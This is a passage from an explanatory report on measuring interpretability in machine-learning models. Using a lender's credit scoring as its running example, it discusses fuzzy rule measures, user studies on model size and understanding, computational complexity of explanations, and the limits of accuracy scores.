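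Many other fuzzy systems blend the outputs of all the rules that fire. Using a single rule is cruder, but a credit officer can then point to that rule as the reason for a decision.

### Four groups of measures

Gacto and colleagues classified the existing interpretability measures by whether they concern complexity or semantics, and by whether they apply to the rule base or the fuzzy partitions. The rule base is the list of rules, and the fuzzy partitions define the words used in those rules.

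| | Rule base | Fuzzy partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Number of rules, number of conditions | Number of membership functions, number of features |
| Semantics | Consistency of rules, number of rules that fire together, transparency of rule structure, cointension | Coverage, normalisation, distinguishability, complementarity, closeness to a reference partition |

The complexity measures are all counts. The most complete one for a rule base, in the view of Gacto and colleagues, is the total number of conditions, because it reflects both how many rules there are and how long they are. Other researchers call it total rule length. If rule *m* has *c*ₘ conditions and there are *M* rules,

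TRL = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*_M.

The lender's three rules have a total rule length of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.

The semantic measures for partitions ask whether the words divide up the range of values sensibly. Coverage means that some word fits every value. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, describe a stricter version with a threshold, which researchers often set at 0.5:

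minimum over *x* of [ maximum over words *j* of μⱼ(*x*) ] ≥ 0.5.

Partition A only just passes, because at an income of 25 or 75 the best-fitting words have a degree of fit of exactly 0.5. Normalisation requires each word to fit at least one value fully, and complementarity requires the words' degrees of fit at each value to add up to about 1.

Distinguishability means that different words have clearly different meanings. One way to measure its absence is to divide the area that two membership functions share by the area they cover between them:

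*S* = area under min(μ_low, μ_medium) / area under max(μ_low, μ_medium).

Identical functions score 1 and functions that never overlap score 0. "Low" and "medium" in partition A score 0.2. Alonso and colleagues point out that distinguishability and coverage conflict to some extent, because functions that are far apart leave gaps between them.

In a rule base, consistency means that rules with similar conditions have similar conclusions. The number of rules that fire together matters because a reader may have to work out their joint effect. Even where a single rule decides, the interaction can mislead. Suppose the lender's engineers add a fourth rule to the end of the list:

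4. If income is high and debt share is high, approve.

The lender never approves high earners with heavy debts, although anyone who reads rule 4 will conclude that it does. Rule 3 fires to the degree that the debt share is high. Rule 4 fires to that degree multiplied by the degree to which income is high, which is at most 1. Rule 4 can therefore tie with rule 3 but never exceed it, and ties go to rule 3 because it comes first.

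Galende, Gacto and colleagues (2014) proposed a measure, the rule meaning index, that detects this fault. For each rule, a tester gives the model an input that fits the rule's conditions perfectly and checks whether the model reaches the rule's conclusion. In classification the index is the proportion of rules that pass:

RMI = (number of rules whose conclusion the model reaches) / (number of rules).

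The lender's four rules score 3/4, although every rule is short and every word in them is well defined.

Researchers agreed on complexity measures much sooner than on semantic ones. Gacto and colleagues found that most earlier work used complexity measures, and that no semantic measure was widely accepted. The semantic measures also overlap. *An empirical study on interpretability indexes through multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* (2011) compared the average number of rules that fire with an index of how well a rule base obeys the laws of logic. Minimising the average number of rules that fire also minimised the index, but the reverse did not hold.

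### Two ways to fail

Suppose the lender's engineers let an algorithm adjust the income words to fit past loans more closely. In the resulting partition B, "low" peaks at 45, while "medium" still peaks at 50 and "high" at 100. Every function still falls to zero 50 thousand from its peak. An income of 40 is now low to degree 0.9 and medium to degree 0.8.

| | Partition A | Partition B |
|---|---|---|
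| Words for income | 3 | 3 |
| Total rule length of the three original rules | 5 | 5 |
| Overlap *S* of "low" and "medium" | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Best fit of any word at the worst-covered income | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The counts are the same, but the words no longer distinguish people by income. The degrees of "low" and "medium" differ by at most 0.1 at any income, so calling an income low instead of medium conveys almost nothing. An income of zero is low only to degree 0.1, and no other word fits it better.

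The change also reverses the decision for the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt share of 0.3. Rule 1 now fires to degree 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is higher than rule 2's 0.48, so the lender refuses the loan. The printed rules are the same as when the loan was approved. An officer who tells the applicant that the reason was a low income would be quoting the model correctly, but the applicant could not know that the model also classifies that income as medium to almost the same degree.

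A model can also be clear in its meaning but too large to read. Say the lender has ten features, describes each with three well-separated words as in partition A, and writes one rule for every combination. That makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules with ten conditions each, or 590,490 conditions in total. At five seconds per condition, an officer would need 820 hours, or more than 100 working days, to read them. The officer could still look up and understand the rule that decided a particular application, but could not say how the lender treats applicants in general.

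This example also shows that the four groups of measures are not independent. Most values lie between two peaks and satisfy two words to some degree, so as many as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules can fire together for a single applicant. Adding features increases a complexity measure (the number of conditions) and worsens a semantic one (the number of rules that fire together).

### What Barsacchi and colleagues measured

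The paper that Ji and colleagues cite is an attempt to keep fuzzy rules short when the data are very large. Francesco Marcelloni, who co-wrote it, had earlier written with Segatori, in *A Multi-objective evolutionary fuzzy system for big data* (2016), that the ability of fuzzy rules to explain their conclusions is hard to preserve when the rules come from a very large amount of data.

Barsacchi and colleagues start by giving each numerical feature seven evenly spaced words and growing a fuzzy decision tree whose branches correspond to these words. Every path from the root to a leaf becomes a candidate rule. An evolutionary algorithm then produces thousands of variants of the classifier by selecting rules, dropping conditions from them, shifting the peaks of the membership functions, and varying the number of words per feature between three and seven. It favours variants that classify more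 of the training data correctly or have a smaller total rule length, and it keeps those that no other variant beats on both counts. The resulting classifiers range from long and accurate to short and less accurate.

The team ran the method on eight public datasets with between 581,012 and 11 million records, covering subjects such as forest cover, network traffic and simulated particle collisions. They repeated each run five times and held back a different fifth of the data for testing each time. These are the averages over the eight datasets:

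| Classifier | Test accuracy | Rules | Total rule length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on the menu | 75.8% | 19.8 | 72.9 |
| Middle of the menu | 74.2% | 11.1 | 29.8 |
| Least accurate on the menu | 66.1% | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Most accurate from the team's earlier method | 76.1% | 39.1 | 116.2 |

The new method produced roughly half as many rules as the earlier method, with no statistically significant difference in accuracy. Moving from the most accurate classifier to one in the middle of the range of classifiers removed more than half of the remaining conditions and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

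The accuracy lost by using a short model depends on the data. On SUSY, a set of particle collisions, the most accurate short classifiers averaged 14.6 rules and classified 78.6 per cent of test cases correctly, compared with 79.6 per cent for a full fuzzy decision tree with 805,076 nodes. On HIGGS, another set of collisions, 14 rules reached 65.0 per cent and a tree with 972,779 nodes reached 71.3 per cent. The 1-point loss on SUSY would matter to few people, but a lender might well want to avoid a loss as large as the 6.3 points on HIGGS.

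Barsacchi and colleagues print one of the SUSY classifiers in full. It has seven rules and 18 conditions and classifies 78.8 per cent of its test cases correctly. The shortest rule assigns a collision to one of the two classes if its missing energy is "medium-low". This rule takes a few seconds to read, but the experiment doesn't test whether a physicist would describe the same collisions as having medium-low missing energy. The labels follow from the number of words a feature has and their order. A feature with three words gets "low", "medium" and "high", and one with seven gets a scale from "very low" to "very high".

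The paper addresses the semantic dimension by restricting the algorithm. The partitions stay strong, the outermost words stay at the ends of the range, and no other peak can move more than halfway towards its neighbour's starting position. The limit of seven words per feature comes from psychological research on how many items people can hold in mind. The paper's evidence for interpretability is its low counts of rules, conditions, features and words, and no people took part in the study. The paper, which is probably the source of the two dimensions, therefore measured complexity and assumed that the restrictions would preserve meaning.

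### Semantic interpretability as agreement

Corrado Mencar and colleagues have a more demanding idea of meaning. In Mencar's chapter with Alonso and Castiello, a fuzzy model has an upper level of rules written in words and a lower level of membership functions attached to those words. In principle the link between the levels is arbitrary. Engineers can attach "low" to any function, and the model will run as long as they do so consistently.

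Readers, however, have their own concept of a low income. Alonso and colleagues treat cointension, a term from Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, as the essence of interpretability. A membership function and a human concept are cointensive if they refer to similar classes of objects. On this view, "low income" is semantically interpretable to the extent that the model and the reader would apply the label to the same people.

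The lender could check this by showing officers a list of incomes and asking which are low. Suppose all of them call 10 thousand low, 70 per cent call 40 thousand low and 10 per cent call 70 thousand low. Partition A gives these incomes degrees of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 for "low". The average gap between the officers and the model is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.27, and nearly two thirds of it comes from the 40 thousand income. Partition A passes the tests of coverage, normalisation and complementarity, but these officers would misread a rule about low incomes.

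The result would depend on which officers the lender asked, and applicants might give different answers. *Looking for a real-world-semantics-based approach to the interpretability of fuzzy systems* criticizes existing studies for focusing mainly on the relation between a model and its user, such as a domain expert or designer. It proposes starting from what the words refer to in the real world. That may work for "freezing", since the freezing point of water doesn't depend on who measures it. It is less clear what could determine the meaning of "low income" other than the people who use the phrase.

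Alonso and colleagues call the two dimensions readability and comprehensibility. Readability depends on how much a person can keep in short-term memory, and comprehensibility on whether the content makes sense to that person. *Fingrams*, a paper on drawing fuzzy rules as networks, uses the same terms. An engineer who searches only for "semantics" and "complexity" will therefore miss some of the literature.

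The distinction also helps explain why Ji and colleagues found interpretability subjective. Alonso and colleagues describe structural measures as objective because they count things, and semantic measures as inherently subjective. Agreement in meaning can't be computed from the model alone, because the model has to be compared with the reader's own understanding. It can still be measured by asking people, as the officers' answers show.

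### Do words that come from data still mean anything?

Meaning was less of a problem in early fuzzy systems because experts wrote the rules. *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (Hüllermeier, 2017) gives the example of a textile expert who used eight rules to describe how the colour of dyed polyester depends on temperature, time and dye concentration. One rule was "if temperature is medium and concentration is high, then colour yield is high". Such a model is small and close to what the expert has in mind.

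During the 1990s, researchers increasingly let algorithms learn the rules and membership functions from data. In Hüllermeier's account, this turned the human from the producer of a model into its consumer, and the new systems did not keep the interpretability of the old ones. One reason is that each rule covers only a small region of the data, so the number of rules needed grows exponentially, or almost exponentially, with the number of inputs. In the lender example, ten features require 59,049 rules, and the real system has 400 features.

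The rest of the criticism is about meaning. An algorithm tunes the membership functions to make accurate predictions, so they need not match any concept that people have. The functions also depend on which cases are in the sample, and outliers can distort them. Even if one person finds a fitting label for a function, others may understand it differently. Showing users the exact membership functions may overwhelm them with technical detail, but showing only the words hides where the meaning may have shifted. Hüllermeier concludes that the fuzzy models that current methods learn from data are no more interpretable than other kinds of model, and often less.

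Fuzzy researchers had conceded part of this years earlier. *Special issue on interpretable fuzzy systems* (2011) states that fuzzy systems are not interpretable in themselves and, without design constraints, "may even become black-boxes". The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether those constraints are good enough.

The restrictions that Barsacchi and colleagues impose would rule out partition B, because "low" has to stay at the bottom of the range, but they still allow some odd partitions. With seven words for incomes from 0 to 100 thousand, the peak of "low" starts at about 17 and the peak of "medium-low" at about 33, and both may move close to 25. An income of 24.9 could then be entirely low and one of 25.1 entirely medium-low. The two functions would hardly overlap, so they would score very well on distinguishability, but the model would reintroduce the sharp cut-off that fuzzy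 words are meant to avoid.

Outliers are a more practical concern because the method spaces its words evenly between the lowest and highest values in the training data. If one applicant earned a million a year, "low" would start at about 167 thousand and could not move below 83 thousand. The rules would describe most of the lender's customers as having very low incomes. Engineers can prevent this by capping extreme values beforehand, but they have to notice the problem first, and it doesn't show up in the accuracy or the rule count.

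Another reply is to measure how far the words have drifted. The GM3M index, which Galende and colleagues extended to more types of fuzzy model, compares each tuned membership function with an original that people have accepted as meaningful. It combines three scores, each of which is 1 if nothing has changed:

GM3M = ∛(δ × γ × ρ).

Here δ falls as the peak moves, γ falls as the function becomes more or less lopsided, and ρ falls as its area changes. The partition's score on each measure is the lowest score among its functions. In one of the paper's examples, a peak moves from 3.5 to 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The scores are 0.562, 0.330 and 0.872, and the index is 0.545. An algorithm can include the index among its goals, giving up some accuracy to keep the words close to their original meaning.

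The index for partition B depends on which functions are compared. If the tester compares B's "low" with A's "low", the peak has moved by 45 thousand, more than the 25 thousand the index allows, so δ falls to its minimum and the index is 0. But the extended version has to handle models whose functions have no names, so it compares each function with the nearest original. For B's "low", that is A's "medium". Their peaks are only 5 thousand apart and their shapes are identical, which gives δ = 0.8 and an index of about 0.93 for the whole partition. This is geometrically correct, but a tester who sees only the 0.93 would conclude that the words had kept their meanings, when B's "low" means nearly what A's "medium" meant.

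The index also depends on the partition used as its reference. Galende and colleagues allow an expert to supply this partition, and a high score then indicates that the model still uses the words roughly as the expert does. In their own studies they use evenly spaced partitions because researchers usually consider these the most interpretable. A high score then means that the words are still evenly spaced, but officers who consider 40 thousand low may not think in even intervals.

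Some designers avoid the problem by calculating the words' membership functions instead of learning them. *A new algorithm for identity verification* (Cpałka, Zalasiński and Rutkowski, 2016) describes a system that checks signatures with the fuzzy words "high similarity" and "low similarity". The system calculates the membership functions directly from a person's reference signatures, so each parameter has a known interpretation. This works because the system only needs to express comparisons with those signatures, whereas the lender has no equivalent formula for a low income.

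Hüllermeier's criticism is therefore strong against fuzzy sets that an algorithm has tuned only for accuracy, and weaker where constraints or an expert's reference partition preserve the meanings of the words. The argument about size is harder to answer. Barsacchi and colleagues got down to about 20 rules from millions of records, but they lost six percentage points of accuracy on HIGGS, and none of their datasets had more than 54 features.

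### Fuzzy models today, and models without rules

Engineers still train fuzzy words, such as "short" and "long", on data. *Evaluating the interpretability of a hierarchical fuzzy rule-based model for shipbreaking*, from 2025, shows a trained partition for ship length that is easy to take in because six numbers describe it completely. The semantic question is whether the people who dismantle ships would divide short ships from long ones at the same lengths, and it is as relevant to this model as it was to those of 2011.

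The split between semantics and complexity is less visible outside fuzzy research. None of the seven definitions compared earlier makes it, and neither does the merged definition of an explanation from August 2026. But Lipton's terms make a similar distinction, since simulatability is largely about complexity and decomposability is about meaning. The two dimensions are therefore not unique to fuzzy models, even if the review's wording probably came from fuzzy research.

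The complexity measures are the easiest to apply to other models, because most models have parts to count. The lender's actual system has 400 features, 500 trees and 31,500 questions, and a linear model has weights. The counts are hard to compare across types of model, a problem Barsacchi and colleagues faced when they compared rules with tree nodes. A difference of four orders of magnitude is convincing despite this problem, though a difference of 20 per cent would not be. Experiments are also needed to establish whether people understand a smaller model better.

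Some of the semantic measures are no longer informative for these trees. Every applicant ends up in exactly one leaf of each tree, so coverage is guaranteed, and a question such as "is the debt share above 0.35?" has no graded words that could overlap. The number of rules that fire together is still informative, because each applicant follows 500 paths at once and no officer can point to a single path as the reason for a refusal. Agreement in meaning also still matters, but it applies to the features. The pipeline's definition of a feature called "stable income" has to match what the officer takes the phrase to mean, and a feature can lose its meaning as the pipeline processes it.

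Models that compute their own internal features are the hardest case because those features have no names. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019) discusses word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent each word by the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. Each position in the list is a dimension that may or may not stand for something. In one model, the dimension on which "pear" scored highest also had "action", "records" and "government" among its top words, and it is difficult to say what these words have in common.

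Silva and colleagues describe a 2012 test of such dimensions by Murphy and colleagues, who took the five highest-scoring words of a dimension, added an intruder and asked people to find it. Given "bathroom", "closet", "attic", "balcony", "quickly" and "toilet", nearly anyone will pick "quickly", because the others are parts of a house. Guessing would succeed one time in six, so a much higher success rate is evidence that the dimension has a meaning people can recognise.

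To adapt the test to a neural network, the lender could show officers the five past applicants who score highest on one of the network's internal features and one who scores low, then ask which of the six doesn't belong. If officers usually pick the low scorer, the feature corresponds to something they can see in the applications, but they may still disagree about what it is. One officer might call it "self-employed" and another "irregular income", and a rule written with either label would mislead the other officer about a salaried applicant who works on commission.

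## Does a simpler model help people understand it?

The easiest interpretability requirement to write is a limit on size, such as "the model shall have no more than 20 rules". A program can check it quickly, and two testers will get the same result. But the lender wants people to understand the model, so the limit is useful only if people understand smaller models better. Researchers long assumed that they do. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) quotes a complaint from 2000 that no study had shown it. Several teams have since run experiments, and whether smaller models helped depended on what people were asked to do.

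### What to count

Engineers can measure the size of a decision tree by its number of questions, its number of leaves or its depth, which is the number of questions on the longest path. They can count the rules or conditions in a list of rules, much as researchers do for fuzzy models, and the features or non-zero weights in a linear model. Leblanc calls a model parsimonious if it uses few features and sparse if it has few non-zero parameters. A model with one weight for each of six features and one for each pair of features has 21 weights, so it would meet a limit of ten features but exceed a limit of ten weights.

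*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) found that some researchers used tree depth or the number of rules as a stand-in for the complexity of an explanation. None of the work surveyed included a real experiment on how long people need to understand an explanation.

Two models of the same size can take very different amounts of work to follow. For example, two decision trees for assessing applicants could each have seven questions and eight leaves. In the first, every path has three questions. The second is a chain, in which one answer to each question ends in a decision and the other leads to the next question. An applicant may have to answer all seven, but if half of the remaining applicants get a decision at each question, the average is only about two. In that case, the chain is quicker than the first tree for most applicants but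 slower for the few who get past the third question.

Putting rules in order can also affect how easily people understand them. In a rule list, the program starts at the top and stops at the first rule that applies. If the tenth rule is "if savings exceed 5,000, approve", it covers only applicants whom the first nine rules missed, so a reader has to keep all nine in mind. In an unordered rule set, each rule can be read on its own. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2016 experiment in which people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from a rule set than from a rule list.

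### Predicting the model

Several experiments suggest that people predict a small model's output better than a large one's, as long as they can see the model. Fürnkranz and colleagues summarise a 2011 experiment by Huysmans and colleagues in which people answered questions about larger models more slowly, less accurately and less confidently. A 2016 study of decision trees also found that larger trees were harder to understand.

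In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues separately varied how many features a model used and whether people could see its formula. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Half of each group saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and the other half saw only its predictions. Another group had no model.

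The two models gave identical rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from how the team presented the models. After practising on 10 apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 new ones. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two-feature formula made the smallest errors in guessing the model's predictions, those who saw no formula made larger ones, and those who saw the eight-feature formula made the largest. The researchers had not planned to compare the eight-feature formula with no formula, but the same pattern appeared when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices typical of the whole United States.

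Lage and colleagues examined which kinds of complexity slow people down. Their participants read rules about which foods or medicines suit imaginary aliens, a subject nobody knows already. The team recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not seem distracted. Participants worked out a recommendation from the rules, checked whether a given recommendation was correct, or said whether that answer would change if one fact about the alien changed. The table shows how much time each kind of complexity added to a correct answer.

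| Change to the rule set | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more item in each conclusion | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Defining the concepts separately, by name | 7.9 s | 13.0 s |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

More rules and longer conclusions had statistically significant effects in only one of the two settings. Repetition had no significant effect in either, and the concepts had significant effects in both.

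An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, such as "missed a payment or overdrew the account". The lender could write out the conditions each time, or define such applicants as "strained" and use that word in the rules. The definition slowed people down, although many engineers would expect it to help. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan.

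A limit on the number of rules would have missed the larger source of difficulty in these figures. Going from two rules to ten added eight or nine seconds, while going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, even though the number of rules stayed at four.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so participants took longer on harder tasks instead of making more mistakes. No rule set had more than ten rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether people start making mistakes at 20 rules or at 200.

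A recent experiment suggests that people can also predict the behavior of some very large models. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining how the algorithm worked. Participants then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher.

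Participants did best when an algorithm met three conditions: the idea behind it came to mind easily, that idea was a single concept, and the algorithm applied the concept as the participant would. Some of the algorithms that met all three used large language models, which can have hundreds of billions of parameters. When an algorithm failed even one condition, participants did little better than guessing, including with some algorithms that only counted certain words.

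The second condition is a form of complexity, but measured in the reader's concepts instead of the model's parts. The third, agreement in meaning, belongs to the semantic dimension. By this account, officers might predict a huge credit model's decisions quite well if it rated applicants much as they would.

However, officers who predict a model's decision by asking what they would do themselves will be right only when its decision matches their own. The cases where the two differ include the model's mistakes, which the lender most needs officers to notice. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which also tested how well people predict a model, accordingly treats prediction as only one part of understanding.

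### Spotting its mistakes

The last apartment in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it predicted far too high a price. Although seeing the formula could have helped people notice this error, those who saw it corrected the prediction less than those who did not. The second experiment gave the same result.

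In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model. This time, those who saw the formula did no worse at correcting the mistake. The researchers suspected that the details of the formula had distracted people from the odd layout, and that guessing the model's prediction first had pulled their own estimates towards it.

They tested the first of these ideas on 800 more people, using only the two-feature model and leaving out the guessing step. Some participants saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, among participants who didn't see the message, those who saw the formula corrected the model less. Among those who did see the message, seeing the formula made no significant difference.

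A size limit would not have solved this problem, because the formula that distracted people had only two features. In the earlier experiments, the number of features had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistake. The warning about unusual apartments helped, and engineers could add a similar warning to a model of any size.

Reading the formula still helped Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues find the flaw. They noticed how much it would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the odd apartments around that. A small, visible model may therefore help an engineer looking for faults, even if it doesn't help an officer working through many applications.

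Researchers have begun to measure this ability separately. Participants in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) have to identify where a model of bicycle rentals performs poorly because its training data had gaps. The correct answers are the ranges in which its predictions differ most from those of a model trained on the full data. The lender could test its officers the same way, by leaving some kinds of loan out of the training data.

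### Making better decisions

A model can be easy to predict without improving anyone's decisions. In the apartment experiments, people with a model estimated ordinary prices more accurately than people without one. They were still less accurate than the model itself, so on average they would have done better to copy its predictions.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow the small visible model more closely than the large hidden one, but found no significant difference. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula made the largest errors in their own price estimates, though the researchers again made this comparison after seeing the data.

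*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports a similar experiment on predicting demand for rental bicycles, with 280 people in the analysis. Participants who could see how the model worked made somewhat smaller errors on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09). The result makes a large benefit unlikely for this task, but a sample of this size could easily miss a small one.

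All these participants were members of the public who worked briefly on unfamiliar tasks. A credit officer who uses the same scorecard every day might learn to use it better, but the experiments did not test this.

### Liking it

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people find shorter rules more plausible. They showed online participants pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered the same or a similar number of cases. For example, one long rule identified an edible mushroom by its gills, stalk, ring and spore colour, while the short rule used only its smell. 258 people gave 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs.

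The team measured the relation between rule length and preference with Kendall's τ, a correlation coefficient that ranges from −1 to 1. A positive value means people preferred the longer rule.

| Subject of the rules | Pairs | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Edible and poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 0.20 |
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Film ratings | 32 | −0.01 (not significant) |

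People did not prefer shorter rules on any subject, and on two subjects they preferred longer ones. Some of them may have misread the word "and". In "we invited friends and colleagues", it makes the group larger, but in a rule, each condition added with "and" narrows what the rule covers. When the researchers included only people who passed test questions about this, the preference disappeared for rules about cities (τ = −0.03) and weakened for rules about mushrooms (τ = 0.28).

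Misreading explains only part of this, because experts also sometimes reject short explanations. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study in which doctors found a decision tree's rules too short and preferred a model that showed how much every attribute counted for or against a diagnosis. In a 2011 experiment, 100 students judged larger models more comprehensible when they knew the subject and smaller ones more comprehensible when they didn't. The lender's officers might therefore distrust a three-rule model because it leaves out things they know to be important.

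"Liking" an explanation can also mean finding it easy to use or finding it convincing. Lage and colleagues asked people how easy each rule set was to use, and the ratings mostly followed response time, so people liked shorter sets better. But an explanation can be easy to use and still be unconvincing. If the only survey question is whether officers are "satisfied" with a model, the answers won't separate these two judgments.

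### How hard is it for a computer to explain a decision?

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare types of model without human participants. They pose precise questions about a model's decisions and call one type of model more interpretable than another if a computer can answer those questions more easily.

One of their questions asks for the smallest set of features that fixes the decision. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that every feature is a yes-or-no fact. Let *M* be the model and *x* the applicant's record. A set of features *S* is a sufficient reason for the decision *M(x)* if

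*M(z) = M(x)* for every possible record *z* that agrees with *x* on all the features in *S*.

Once the features in *S* are known, nothing else in the file can change the outcome. A refusal letter could give these features as the reasons: "We refused your application because you missed a payment and have no steady income, and no other information would have changed this."

Suppose a scorecard approves applicants with at least 6 points. It gives 4 points for a steady job, 3 for no missed payments, 2 for a low debt share, and 1 each for savings, owning a home and an old account. An applicant with everything except savings and a home scores 10. The job and the payment record alone guarantee 7 points, so together they are a sufficient reason for approval. The job and the low debt share are also sufficient, since they guarantee 6. No single feature guarantees 6, so the smallest sufficient reasons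 have two features.

For any linear model, a computer can find a smallest sufficient reason for a decision by ranking the features by how much they contributed to it, then taking them from the top until the remaining features can no longer reverse the decision. With 400 features, this takes almost no time.

This shortcut doesn't work for decision trees. The features on the applicant's path through the tree always form a sufficient reason, but some of them may be unnecessary. For example, a tree might first check whether the applicant owns a home, then check every applicant for missed payments and refuse anyone who has missed one. The path contains two features, but the missed payment alone is enough for a refusal. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) notes that a path can contain arbitrarily many more features than a sufficient reason needs.

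A computer can shorten the list by removing features one at a time, as long as the decision stays fixed. According to *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), this quickly produces a set from which nothing more can be removed. But a different set might be smaller, and finding the smallest one is NP-complete. No algorithm can do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the tree unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

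Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to ensembles in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*. In the table below, "easy" means a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and "hard" means none exists unless P = NP. "Harder" means the question would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly.

| Question about a decision | Linear model | Decision tree | Ensemble of trees | Neural network |
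|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Easy | Hard | Harder | Harder |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| How many of the possible records with these features would the model approve? | Hard | Easy | Hard | Hard |

The table supports the common belief that neural networks are harder to explain than linear models or single trees. It doesn't show which of the two simpler types is more interpretable, because each does better on one question. The linear model's one "hard" entry would also change to "easy" if its weights were small whole numbers, as they are in most scorecards.

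For ensembles, the number of trees matters more than their size. Bassan and colleagues proved that the questions stay hard even if every tree is tiny. If the number of trees is small and fixed, every question in the table except the first becomes easy. The running time of their algorithms grows roughly as *mᵏ* for *k* trees with *m* leaves each. Each of the lender's trees has 64 leaves, so two trees would give 64² = 4,096, which a computer can handle easily. All 500 would give 64⁵⁰⁰, a number with more than 900 digits. Ensembles of linear models are worse, because combining just two makes most of the questions hard.

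These results describe the worst case. Programs that solve logical formulas can answer some of these questions for real ensembles, and small models are rarely hard to analyze. For example, a tree with 20 leaves has 19 splits, so it uses at most 19 features. A computer can find the smallest sufficient reason by trying at most 2¹⁹ = 524,288 sets of features.

A more serious limitation is that the theory measures only the work of finding an answer, not of reading it. Suppose a linear model gives one point for each of 400 features and approves at 200 points. A computer can find the smallest sufficient reason for an approval immediately, but that reason contains 200 features, and no applicant could make sense of a letter that listed them all. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their notion of interpretability is definitive, and they acknowledge that most definitions refer to human beings.

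### What a limit of 20 rules can guarantee

If the lender also limits each rule to three conditions, the model has at most 60 conditions, and an officer who needs five seconds for each can read it in five minutes. The lender needs this limit because engineers could otherwise join any number of rules with "or" and count the result as one.

Applying both limits still leaves a loophole, because neither restricts the features. The model "if the risk score is above 0.6, refuse" has one rule and one condition, so it would pass any size limit, but the risk score could be the output of the 500 trees. Engineers can also create this problem unintentionally. For example, the share of income spent on debt is one feature but summarises hundreds of transactions. The requirement would also have to limit how the pipeline computes its features.

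With these additions, a size limit can guarantee that the model is short enough to read and that a computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for any decision. It probably also makes the model easier to predict, if officers can see it and understand its terms. It does not ensure that they will notice when the model is wrong about an unusual applicant. The apartment experiments suggest two easier ways to help with that, which are warning officers when an application is unusual and asking for their own judgement before they see the model's decision.

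## Why does a high accuracy score not explain a black box?

Accuracy is the share of a model's predictions that are correct. Ji and colleagues complained in 2020 that researchers attend to indicators like this one while the black box stays hard to explain. They were right, because calculating an accuracy score uses no information about how the model reached its predictions.

### What goes into the score

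To measure accuracy, engineers set aside a test set, which is a collection of cases with known outcomes that the model did not see during training. If there are *n* cases, *h(xᵢ)* is the model's prediction for case *i* and *yᵢ* is what actually happened, then

accuracy = (number of cases where *h(xᵢ)* = *yᵢ*) / *n*.

Accuracy can mislead when one outcome is rare. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, used hospital records in which patients died during 8,417 of 422,534 admissions. A rule that predicted survival for everyone would be 98 per cent accurate on these records. For models that output a risk, researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC) instead, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing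 scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Engineers can also use a table called a confusion matrix to count each kind of error separately, such as loans wrongly approved and loans wrongly refused.

An engineer can compute all of these scores from the predictions and outcomes alone, without the model or the applicants' files. Honegger (2018) points out in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* that a prediction can be very close to the true value even if nobody understands how the model arrived at it.

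### Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time

Suppose the lender tests two models on the same 1,000 past applicants. Each model misjudges 100 applicants, with no overlap between the two groups.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | 800 | 100 |
| **Model A wrong** | 100 | 0 |

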